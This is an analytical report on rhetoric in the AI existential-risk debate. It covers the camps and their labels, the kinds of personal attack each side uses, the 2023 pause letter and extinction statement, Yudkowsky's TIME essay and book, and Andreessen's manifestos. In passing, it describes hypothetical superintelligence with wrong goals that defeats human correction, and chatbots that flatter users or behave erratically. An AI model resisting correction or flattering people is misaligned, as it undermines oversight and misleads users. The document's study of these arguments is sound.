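# Doomer and accelerationist rhetoric in the debate over AI risk

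## The camps, their labels and the kinds of personal attack

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI systems drive humanity extinct or permanently take control of its future. People who consider the risk serious usually argue that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and that nobody yet knows how to give such a system goals that reliably match what humans want. They argue that a system with slightly wrong goals and much greater ability than humans would defeat any attempt to correct it, even without malice. The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, which turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people.

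In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, the journalist Singal told general readers in autumn 2026 that some smart people take warnings about AI risk seriously and others call them hysterical nonsense. Since 2023 the two groups have argued in open letters, manifestos, campaign advertisements and social media posts. Much of what they write concerns the other side's income, friends and sincerity.

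### Who disagrees with whom

This report uses "risk advocates" as a neutral name for people who argue in public that AI poses an existential risk. Some are academics, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, a computer science prize. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a company that builds advanced AI.

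Accelerationists want AI developed faster and with few legal limits. They expect it to bring medical advances, higher productivity and better living standards, and those on the "tech right" add that regulation would let China overtake the United States. The best known are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose manifestos state the position most fully, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry. They also "make their fortunes on its success", according to eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP.

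Present-harms critics hold that talk of extinction draws attention from damage AI does now, such as biased hiring software, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, is a leading voice. The campaign group behind AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects that treating superintelligence as destiny places it above democratic governance and corporate accountability. These critics reject the accelerationists as firmly as the risk advocates. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, describe doomers and boosters as "two sides of the same coin", because both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. (First on their reading list is a book of their own, so they have something to sell as well.)

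A fourth group doubts that AI will become so capable, or that it will do so suddenly. Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, has dismissed warnings of extinction for years. Others regard AI as a "normal technology", powerful but neither a salvation nor a catastrophe. These doubts don't imply a view on regulation, since a person can think superintelligence is far off and still want strict rules for facial recognition.

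Journalists classify these people differently. AFP called Amodei, Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky "doomers" and counted LeCun among the accelerationists. Eleven days later, Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* listed Hinton as a "safetyist" and placed Yudkowsky and Amodei under effective altruism. That movement uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do good, and its donors fund much work on AI risk. The station also included a category for the populist right, because Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, had just appeared with the socialist senator Bernie Sanders to demand restrictions on AI.

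### Three meanings of "doomer"

The word "doomer" covers at least three beliefs, which AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* sets out. The site's volunteers want to prevent an AI catastrophe, so they have a side in the matter, but the distinctions hold whoever draws them:

1. Extinction from AI is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it. Many AI researchers and several heads of AI companies believe this.
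2. Extinction is highly probable, though still worth fighting. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believe this.
3. Extinction is certain, and trying to prevent it is pointless. Fatalists of this kind are common in arguments about climate change and rare in arguments about AI.

Lina Khan is a clear example of someone who holds the first belief. When she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, an interviewer asked for her p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?*, she called herself an optimist and, when asked whether that meant zero, answered "no, no, more like 15%". She therefore thought humanity would probably avoid such a catastrophe.

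Suppose a critic calls Khan a doomer and replies that nobody can know the future, that prophets of the end have always been wrong and that despair paralyses people. Each remark has some force against a person who is certain of extinction, but none addresses Khan's estimate of 15%. To answer her, the critic would have to argue that the probability is far lower, or that the available precautions would fail or cost too much. The label "doomer" makes this omission easy to miss, because readers who agree that fatalism is silly come away thinking that the critic has answered Khan.

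Risk advocates can benefit from the same looseness. A speaker may tell an audience that AI will almost certainly kill everyone and then, when asked for proof, claim only that even a small chance deserves attention. The second claim is much easier to defend, but it doesn't support the first.

Labels are more precise when they are tied to a number. The researcher Rob Bensinger proposed "AGI-wary" for people with a p(doom) of about 2 to 20%, "AGI-alarmed" for 20 to 80% and "AGI-grim" for anything higher, where AGI means AI with general human-level ability. He called people below 2% "AGI risk fractionalists". Amodei has put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25% and Yudkowsky's figure is above 95%, so Amodei would be "AGI-alarmed" and Yudkowsky "AGI-grim". Bensinger also suggested separate words for what people want done, since a person's probability estimate doesn't determine which policies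 they support, but none of his terms caught on.

### Where the labels came from, and whether "doomer" is fair

"Doomer" is older than the debate over AI. By 2008 it referred to people on internet forums who expected society to collapse when oil ran out. Ten years later, users of the anonymous message board 4chan were drawing cartoon characters with names that rhymed with "boomer", and their Doomer was a man in his twenties who had stopped trying. The word then spread to people who thought climate catastrophe was unavoidable. It already suggested giving up before anyone applied it to AI, which may be why people who think AI is dangerous are also taken to have given up.

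"P(doom)" came from risk advocates' own circles. It borrows the notation of probability theory, in which P(A) is the probability of an event A. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use it, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, the rationalist forum Yudkowsky founded. It reached newspapers in 2023, after the release of GPT-4.

The accelerationists chose their own name, "e/acc", short for "effective accelerationism". It combines "effective altruism" with "accelerationism" to mock the former. The earliest known use is in a newsletter that four pseudonymous writers published in May 2022. Supporters put "e/acc" in their social media profiles, and they use "decel", from "decelerationist", as an insult for anyone who wants AI development slowed.

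People who object to "doomer" point out that almost nobody chose it. TechTarget found that it was used more often as a pejorative than as a self-description, and one interviewee had never heard anyone in AI safety adopt it. A few people do, such as Liron Shapira, who hosts debates on the subject and calls himself a doomer with a p(doom) of roughly 50%. A forum post, *some reasons to not say doomer*, argues that the label turns a belief, which evidence can change, into an identity that people defend. It also argues that the label is ambiguous. The writer had taken it to mean a p(doom) above 80%, but asked around at a party and found that others understood it differently. The post recommends "AI pessimist" or "AI concerned", or preferably a plain description of what the person thinks.

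Defenders of the word "doomer" reply that a movement spending millions on a political programme needs a name, and that its members have failed to supply one. "AI safety" also covers people who work on bias and misuse. Yudkowsky's coinage, "AI notkilleveryoneism", never spread. "AI pessimist" also fits Gebru and Bender, who expect plenty of harm from AI but scorn the extinction argument. A participant in the discussion under another forum post, *What's in a name*, recalled that a search for a substitute had ended with "AI prepper", which did not impress them. AISafety.info, though sympathetic to the movement, concedes that no alternative has gained traction.

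Risk advocates may also have invited some of these attacks. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King argues that "p(doom)" became a way for insiders to signal membership and an easy target for outsiders, who answered complicated philosophy with a catchy insult. He advises his own side to tell general audiences simply that the technology is risky.

The lack of an accepted name is a fair excuse for a headline writer who needs one word for thousands of people, but a critic of one person has less excuse, because the critic can always report what that person claims. A new term, "apocaloptimist", comes from the title of a documentary about AI by Daniel Roher. It means someone who sees both the danger and the promise.

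### How many sides there are

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, tested the picture of two camps against the published literature. They described the stereotypes of "Ethics" (roughly the present-harms critics) and "Alignment" (roughly the risk advocates), collected each side's complaints about the other, and listed what the stereotypes leave out. People differ on whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether openly released models are dangerous, whether AI companies hold too much power and how much control anyone has over the course of technology. Many hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. The two camps also share more than they admit, including distrust of AI companies and support for many of the same laws. They surveyed nobody, so their essay shows that mixed positions exist but not how common they are.

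*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines where opposing arguments about AI diverge, using episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show, from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately broke each guest's remarks on AI into conclusions and their premises, and a third merged the results. The models sorted the premises into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and value judgements. They also filled in premises that speakers had left unstated. This produced 1,943 conclusions, 209 of them about existential risk. The models then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and found a direct contradiction in 82% of the 9,182 pairs.

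In each contradictory pair, the root disagreements are those that would remain if the others were settled. Claims about cause and effect made up 40% of these roots and forecasts 26%. If disagreements had followed the mix of premises in the two arguments, the shares would have been 29% and 11%. Facts made up 19%, half the share expected from that mix, and values 11%, also less than expected.

LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, are an example of this. LeCun argued that capability will arrive gradually, that new techniques will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage, and that personal AI assistants will block hostile AI persuasion as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, saying it would require the most complex software ever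 written to stay free of bugs for a century or more. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about three questions that calling LeCun reckless or Yampolskiy a fanatic doesn't settle: whether progress will be slow enough for safety work to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could repair a disaster, and whether the historical pattern of threat and countermeasure applies when the first failure is final.

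The study also suggests that neither camp reasons uniformly. The models catalogued 38 causal mechanisms on one side of the extinction debate and 32 on the other. The main pessimistic mechanism, a superintelligence whose goals have no place for humans, appeared in only 14 chains of reasoning. Refuting one risk advocate therefore leaves most of the others unanswered, and the same is true of refuting one optimist.

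These results come from the guests of one podcast, who are not a representative sample of the public, and its conversations lean towards science and technology. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check the later judgement of where two chains conflict. The study also began by sorting conclusions into optimistic, pessimistic and neutral, so it cannot show how many camps there are. Bristow and colleagues, by contrast, find a difference of values. The Alignment side leans towards the greatest good of the greatest number, including future generations, while the Ethics side leans towards helping those who are worst off now. The two findings are compatible if values matter more in the dispute with critics who focus on present harms than in the dispute over whether AI could kill everyone.

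### The kinds of ad hominem

An ad hominem argument attacks the speaker instead of the claim. Experimenters have measured whether such attacks persuade people, but whether they should is a question of logic, and the answer depends on the kind of attack.

The simplest personal attack is the insult. eNCA reports that accelerationists call risk advocates a doomsday "cult". The Japanese columnist yomoyomo (2026), in *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』、そしてアポカロプティミストとして生きること*, reports that Gebru uses the same word for the whole AI industry, with its preachers of the end times and their followers. Risk advocates insult people too. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Alexander called the psychologist's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He promised to answer Pinker's arguments before impugning his honour, so readers can tell the arguments from the insults.

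An allegation of interest is a claim that the speaker profits from the belief. In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) described a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) discussed the executives' warnings alongside their growing wealth. Accelerationists say that risk advocates are a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which a firm uses regulation to protect itself from competitors. yomoyomo, who is not an accelerationist, suspects the same motive behind Amodei's call for a slowdown.

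Guilt by association attacks a claim by linking the people who hold it to disreputable people or ideas. Some present-harms critics trace concern about human extinction from AI to eugenics, through a group of futurist ideologies they call TESCREAL. From the opposite political direction, a US Defense Department post in September 2026 read "Americanism, not effective altruism". Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency magnate convicted of fraud in 2023, was a prominent effective altruist, but his crimes are not evidence about whether a superintelligence would be controllable.

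A charge of inconsistency is a claim that a person's conduct contradicts their words. Amodei often faces it because he warns about AI while building it. Masayuki Hatta, quoted by yomoyomo, asks why Anthropic is going ahead with a share offering that may raise up to $100 billion when its own prospectus acknowledges an existential danger.

The last kind of personal attack explains a belief by the believer's psychology. Bender and colleagues describe a "subculture" that "fervently believes they are building a machine god". According to Bristow and colleagues, some on the risk side have likewise dismissed the complaints of present-harms critics as a fight over status.

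### When an attack on the speaker is relevant

A personal attack is relevant to the extent that the audience has to take the speaker's word for something. People do this with observations they cannot repeat, promises, and expert judgements they cannot assess. The speaker's honesty, competence and incentives matter in those cases, but not where the audience can examine the reasons directly.

By this test an insult is almost never relevant. A connection matters little unless it shows who pays or instructs the speaker. Inconsistency is relevant to whether speakers are sincere and whether they will keep their promises. Amodei might keep building AI because he does not believe his own warnings, or because he believes less careful people would build it anyway. The difference should matter to listeners deciding whether to trust Anthropic's assurances, but it does not change the probability of catastrophe.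 Psychological explanations are the weakest because they are available for every position. Dread and the wish to belong could produce risk advocates, and optimism and a large shareholding could produce accelerationists. A critic who uses such an explanation to account for a false belief must also first show that the belief is false.

Accusations of self-interest are the hardest kind of personal attack to judge, because the interest is so often real. Bristow and colleagues list what AI companies gain from talk of extinction: publicity for the power of their products, rules that burden smaller competitors, less attention to copyright and surveillance, easier recruitment and more investment. These gains give the companies a motive, but they may not outweigh the drawbacks, since warnings can also frighten customers and bring laws that the companies would hate. The list also doesn't cover academics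 with no financial stake in an AI company.

Suppose an AI company announces that its unreleased model can break into well-defended computer networks, and calls for a law under which only licensed firms may train such models. The company can afford a licence, but many of its rivals cannot. Its evidence is an unpublished internal test. Because readers cannot check the result and it favours the company's business, they should be less confident in it until outside evaluators have run the test. They should not conclude that the model must be harmless, since companies with a motive to exaggerate sometimes report the truth.

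Now suppose the company also argues that developers should have a way to verify a system's goals before they make systems much more capable. Its premises are that developers cannot yet verify what goals a trained system has, that they plan to make systems much more capable, and that a capable system with the wrong goals could do irreversible damage. Anyone can check these premises against published research and the companies' announced plans, and can judge whether the conclusion follows. Neither the company's stake in the licensing law nor dishonesty among its executives would be a reason to reject any part of the argument.

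The same standard applies to Huang. His sales are a reason to discount any private forecast he gives of the benefits of faster development. But economists can test an argument that licences would hurt small firms, so his sales are no reason to reject it. Even when an argument can be tested, a speaker's interest justifies looking for premises the speaker had reason to leave out. The company in the example has argued for checking systems before they grow more capable, but not that a licence, which would benefit it financially, is the best way to do so.

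## Warnings of extinction: the open letters of 2023 and "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Four texts brought the extinction warning to a wide public. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, and Yudkowsky published an essay in *TIME* arguing that six months was far too little. In May 2023 several hundred scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The writers differ in how certain they sound, what they want governments to do, and how much of their case readers can check for themselves.

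### Six months or indefinitely

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write safety rules, which independent auditors would enforce. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, added in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other research and products already on the market could continue. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May there were 27,565.

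The letter is cautious in tone. It says that AI "can pose profound risks", never uses the word "extinction", and presents the worst outcomes as questions, such as whether to build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". This wording let people worried about propaganda sign alongside people worried about human survival. Asking questions also avoided the need to explain how GPT-4's successors would get from writing text to replacing anyone. The letter leaves that to its footnotes, which cite both believers in existential risk and a paper by Gebru and Bender, who reject it.

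The signatories' best argument quoted OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" developers might need independent review before training new systems. The signatories answered that the point had come. Readers can judge that argument whatever they think of Musk. They have more reason to be wary of the threshold, because a halt above the level of GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI while its rivals caught up, and two signatories, Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy, ran AI companies.

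Soares signed the letter. Yudkowsky refused, and wrote in TIME that it understated the danger. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, track every GPU sold, and lower the limit on computing power as training methods improved.

He started from the risk advocates' usual premise that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the right goals. He blamed this on the way developers train AI, by adjusting vast arrays of numbers that nobody can interpret. Engineers normally learn from failure, he added, but nobody would survive a failure with superintelligence to try again. He concluded that nobody should build one until the science is far better, which he thought could take thirty years or more.

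He supported this argument by comparing humanity to a ten-year-old playing a top chess program, or *Australopithecus* fighting *Homo sapiens*. These comparisons illustrate what happens when a far stronger opponent wants to win, but they apply only if AI becomes that much stronger and is an opponent, which are the points in dispute. Yudkowsky also quoted an email from his partner about a little girl's first lost tooth, and described the grief of thinking that she would not grow up. The email is good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't support his argument. He began by calling everyone's death the "most likely result" and ended by writing that "everyone will die". His reasons support a high probability, but not the certainty of the second claim.

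### The air-strike passage

Critics seized on Yudkowsky's proposals for enforcement. He argued that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He asked nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs, and to put preventing human extinction from AI above preventing a full nuclear war.

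Futurism quoted the air-strike sentence correctly but told readers that Yudkowsky wanted AI shut down "by any means necessary", a phrase he had not used. A Lifeboat Foundation repost preserves the story's headline, *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers*. The headline is not false, since an air strike is a bombing, but it omits that states would carry out the strike, and only to enforce an international ban.

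Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, fairly summarizes how Yudkowsky ranks the two. The article is less accurate, because Vice wrote that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that continue their research. In his text, the nuclear danger is that a nuclear power might retaliate for the loss of its data centre. Vice also mentioned that he once banned a thought experiment from his forum, which has no bearing on treaties. Vice's strongest objection didn't depend on misreading him. It was that the most likely targets were in the United States and China, and either country would treat a strike on its soil as the start of a war.

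Some of Yudkowsky's sympathisers erred in the other direction, by understating his proposal. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant described it as "international treaties with teeth". Another objected, correctly, that Yudkowsky wanted attacks on offending countries "whether or not they sign up to the treaty". The second participant had also written loosely about pre-emptive strikes, and edited his comment when a reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's essay set conditions for a strike and did not call for one at present.

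Yudkowsky responded in two notes, now appended to the TIME essay. The first, dated 30 March, answered the charge that he had called for "violence". He wrote that every law rests on force, and that critics were punishing him for being honest about this when they should have argued that his proposal did not justify the force it required. He also distinguished lawful force, which people can foresee and avoid, from unlawful force. In the second note, a day later, he denied having proposed nuclear strikes and endorsed the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He said that stating the threat in advance would make war by miscalculation less likely.

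Yudkowsky conceded that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, so an alliance that bombed a non-signatory would be doing something extraordinary. He offered Israel's 1981 strike on the unfinished Osirak reactor in Iraq as a precedent. A participant in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* replied that the strike was neither lawful nor based on a treaty. This damages Yudkowsky's defence more than the misquotations do. His distinction clearly separates a government enforcing a ban from a man with a truck bomb, but it works less well for a country that never accepted the ban, which could reasonably regard the strike as an act of war.

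Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, written in 2026 after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and opponents accused risk advocates of incitement. He recalled that TIME had given him one day to write his original essay. He called "bombing datacenters" a fabricated quotation and said that the accelerationists who used it had lied. He is right that nobody should put those words in quotation marks, but some people who misreport him are mistaken rather than lying. One forum commenter who had accused him of advocating nuclear strikes reread the essay and withdrew the claim, saying he had misremembered. An accurate summary would be that Yudkowsky asked states to ban large training runs everywhere and to enforce the ban with conventional military force if necessary, even against a nuclear-armed country that had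 not agreed to it.

### One sentence for everyone

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *Statement on AI Risk*, which both Altman and Yudkowsky were willing to sign. It holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability or date for extinction, does not explain how it would happen and proposes no policy. A blogger, in a post also called *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), welcomed the statement's brevity and noted Yudkowsky's change from March.

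The organisers kept the Statement short so that people who disagreed about everything else could sign. According to Courthouse News, the scientists in the coalition might not have agreed on the most likely risks or the best remedies. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, gave the New York Times the same reason and described the Statement as a "coming-out" for executives who had voiced their fears only in private. The preamble, more than twice as long as the Statement according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), also aimed to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. A scientist who privately fears extinction but expects ridicule will keep quiet. Once the names are public, that scientist knows that respected colleagues agree, and that everyone else knows it too.

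The statement gives no argument, so readers have only the names of its signatories to go on. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing the release, listed Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and noted that Meta was missing. The list is reasonable evidence that informed people take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how large the danger is or whether a pause would help, because the signatories did not have to agree on either.

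The organisers also exaggerated their own statement. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* referred to a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories had agreed only that both risks belonged on a list of global priorities, not that they were equal. The headline is misleading by the same standard as Futurism's.

Critics of the industry replied that the company heads had signed for publicity. The suspicion is plausible, since talk of extinction advertises the power of their products, as Bristow and colleagues noted. Signing also committed them to nothing. Altman could rank the risk of extinction with nuclear war and go on training larger models, so his signature is little evidence of what OpenAI would give up for safety. But publicity is a poor explanation for the whole Statement. It doesn't explain why academics signed, or why Meta's leaders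 didn't, although they would have gained the same publicity. Hendrycks's remark about private fears would be strong evidence of the executives' sincerity if he had not organised the Statement. He told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". Critics concerned with present harms complained separately that talk of those stakes distracts from damage AI already does.

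### Why some people disagreed

In a survey of Americans, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, found that 59% agreed with the Statement and 26% disagreed. For a second survey, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, it recruited 1,101 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them whether they agreed and why. One researcher sorted the written answers of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and a second checked the sorting. An answer could count under several themes.

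| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Many people in the largest group objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Others thought climate change was more urgent. People younger than the median age gave this kind of answer more often than older people (43.3% against 27.8%), though the researchers had not predicted the difference and want a larger sample to confirm it. The comparison conveyed the scale of the danger in a few words, but someone who disagrees with the Statement because of it may still want AI regulated.

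Those who answered that the danger did not exist yet often treated the point as decisive. They assumed that no work was needed until the danger appeared, which is true only if there would then be enough time to act. The Statement is too short to include a reply to this argument.

These figures come from paid volunteers, and the researchers did not weight them to match the US population. The researchers also acknowledge that people invent reasons for opinions they hold on other grounds. None of the eight themes concerns the motives of the company heads, but the question was about the sentence, not its signatories.

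### How plainly to state the conclusion

The book is the least guarded of the four texts. Penguin's promotional description of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls superintelligence a "global suicide bomb" and calls for an immediate halt to its development. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, and they again want states to be ready to bomb data centres that break the rules. They write of their title, "We do not mean that as hyperbole," a line quoted in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*.

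The book's title is conditional, leaving open whether anyone will build a superintelligence, and the book was written to prevent that. Yudkowsky has made this easy to miss. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls Yudkowsky's post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, that announced MIRI's new strategy as "death with dignity".

When the blogger Scott Alexander was deciding which AI safety groups should receive grants, he asked MIRI roughly why it speaks like this. He reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that MIRI answered "moral clarity". Moderates in the field, including Alexander, put the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 5 to 30% and want honest companies, better research and time to learn. They believe that a measured tone keeps academics, officials and firms listening. Alexander estimates that MIRI puts the chance at around 95% or more,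 and says it believes the public is tired of cautious phrasing and will respond to people who say what they think. He notes that both sides would hold their views regardless of the publicity, though each is sure its own message is the better publicity.

Another argument is that someone who expects everyone to die but asks only for a six-month pause misleads the audience about both the problem and its solution. Yudkowsky had heard that people outside the industry, on first learning of the risk, tended to say "maybe we should not build AGI, then". He wrote in TIME that they deserved to know how much it would take to stop it from being built.

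People who share the worry objected to the TIME essay from the start. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one feared that the essay would damage the field's credibility with people who wanted AI to be both safe and useful. Another cited the boy who cried wolf, warning that if several years passed without a disaster, the next alarm would be harder to sound. Others answered that a radical wing can make moderates look reasonable, and that the essay had already come up at a White House press briefing. One participant sent it to four friends outside the movement. The first found extinction hard to picture but deferred to the experts and favoured a drastic slowdown. The second also wanted safeguards, but found the essay overwrought and noticed missing links in its argument. An anecdote on the page of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is less favourable. Someone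 who had tried to interest possible funders in AI safety found that they took the phrase to mean stopping AI and were annoyed to hear so "dumb" an idea, and guessed that the TIME essay was a big factor.

Anecdotes can't settle which message works, and experiments that show different messages to different people are better evidence. But the forum discussion did show that, whatever the tone, the case for Yudkowsky's plan depends on how likely the reader already thinks extinction is. One participant thought the plan sensible for someone who put the risk above 99% and "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20%. If, hypothetically, the treaty halved the risk, it would remove almost 50 percentage points for a person who started at 99% but only 5 for a person who started at 10%, and both would face the same added danger of nuclear war. Readers who are asked to accept that danger need to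 know why they should put the risk of extinction near 99% to begin with.

Several of the book's reviewers did not find that reason in it. Clara Collier, who says she worries about superintelligence herself, made the most detailed case. In *More Was Possible*, she argues that the book's claim that humanity gets only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence depends on AI leaping from far below human ability to far above it. If progress were slower, researchers could learn from weaker systems and catch dangerous ones early. The book mentions the leap in two sentences of its introduction and does not defend it. Yudkowsky told her that his argument doesn't need the leap. She disagrees, because without a sudden jump she can't see why every attempt at control must fail.

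Collier also questions the book's use of evidence. The book compares training an AI with human evolution. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, but people invented contraception, so the book argues that an AI trained to please its users may end up wanting something equally remote from pleasing them. Collier points out that today's systems learn from human writing, and that when they misbehave their motives tend to be familiar. A chatbot flatters people because flattery keeps them talking. The book cites the jealous outbursts of a Microsoft chatbot in 2023 as a sign of alien minds, but omits that developers have since made such behaviour very rare. She agrees with the book that the same fixes may fail on stronger systems, but objects that it uses present-day AI as evidence when it supports the thesis and calls it irrelevant when it doesn't.

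Reviewers with no prior commitment to the cause were divided. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes most regulation, saw a "daisy chain of thought experiments". A reader who had looked forward to the book complained in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* of a "completely abstract argument". Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, reminded Guardian readers that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That failed prediction is a fair reason to discount his confidence. Shariatmadari added that a serial doom-monger can "still be right", and that readers have every incentive to disbelieve the book. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* held that only the truth of the claim was worth reviewing. The extreme conclusion did not stop critics from engaging with the case, though the moderates might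 have feared it would. Collier objected to missing premises, and those objections would apply equally to a politely worded book.

Alexander liked the evolutionary comparison but wondered, on Astral Codex Ten, whether the book spends its effort on the step that people doubt. Rethink Priorities' survey somewhat supports his suspicion. Its respondents mostly talked about other priorities and about timing, and fewer than one in ten said that humans would stay in control. Alexander would have preferred an argument for why people, who sensibly ignore most prophecies of disaster, should make an exception for AI. Fear of overpopulation once led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people, yet in early 2020 the world dismissed a virus that was plainly going to spread. He still recommends the book to general readers, while Collier tells them to read Yudkowsky's blog posts from the 2000s, where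 he makes the full argument.

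## Andreessen's manifestos and effective accelerationism

One week after the Center for AI Safety published its sentence about extinction, Marc Andreessen answered the warnings in an essay of nearly 7,000 words. He posted it on the website of a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded, which invests in AI companies. In *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, Shin (2023) reported that Andreessen told a podcast host he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Four months later he published a manifesto that barely mentions extinction and attacks almost everyone who wants technology slowed for any reason. Both texts combine testable arguments with attacks on people who disagree.

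### The case for building faster

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argues that human intelligence produced science, medicine and higher living standards, so machines that add to it should produce more of them. He also argues that every important technology, from electric light to the internet, has set off a moral panic, but admits that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to fear. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes no such concession and treats fear of AI as one more panic of a kind that has always turned out to be mistaken.

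In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth, because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of its value and everyone else gets the rest. He also lists problems that inventions solved, such as starvation (the Green Revolution), darkness (electric light) and isolation (the internet).

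This history is good evidence that new technologies usually help people, and anyone who predicts disaster from AI should explain why it is different. But Andreessen selected the examples. The newsletter Slow Boring accused him of "smuggling" the internet onto a list of useful inventions. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the June essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a technology, and why the archive of old panics that Andreessen recommends omits such people. The historical record also cannot include an invention that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to record it.

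Andreessen says the extinction argument rests on a "category error". He writes that AI is code that people own and control, and that it has no goals because it isn't alive. But people who warn about AI risk claim that humans will lose control of systems that become capable enough, not that AI will come alive. A chess program can beat people without having any desires. Andreessen assumes that people will stay in control of AI, but he doesn't argue for it. Jacobs noticed that he also changes his description of AI to suit the point he is making. Andreessen says every child will have an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor, but he describes AI as only mathematics when he discusses the risks.

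Andreessen asks people who warn about AI risk what would prove their prediction wrong and how anyone would know that danger was near. These are fair questions, and people who can't answer them should be less confident. They apply equally to his prediction that AI will never develop goals of its own.

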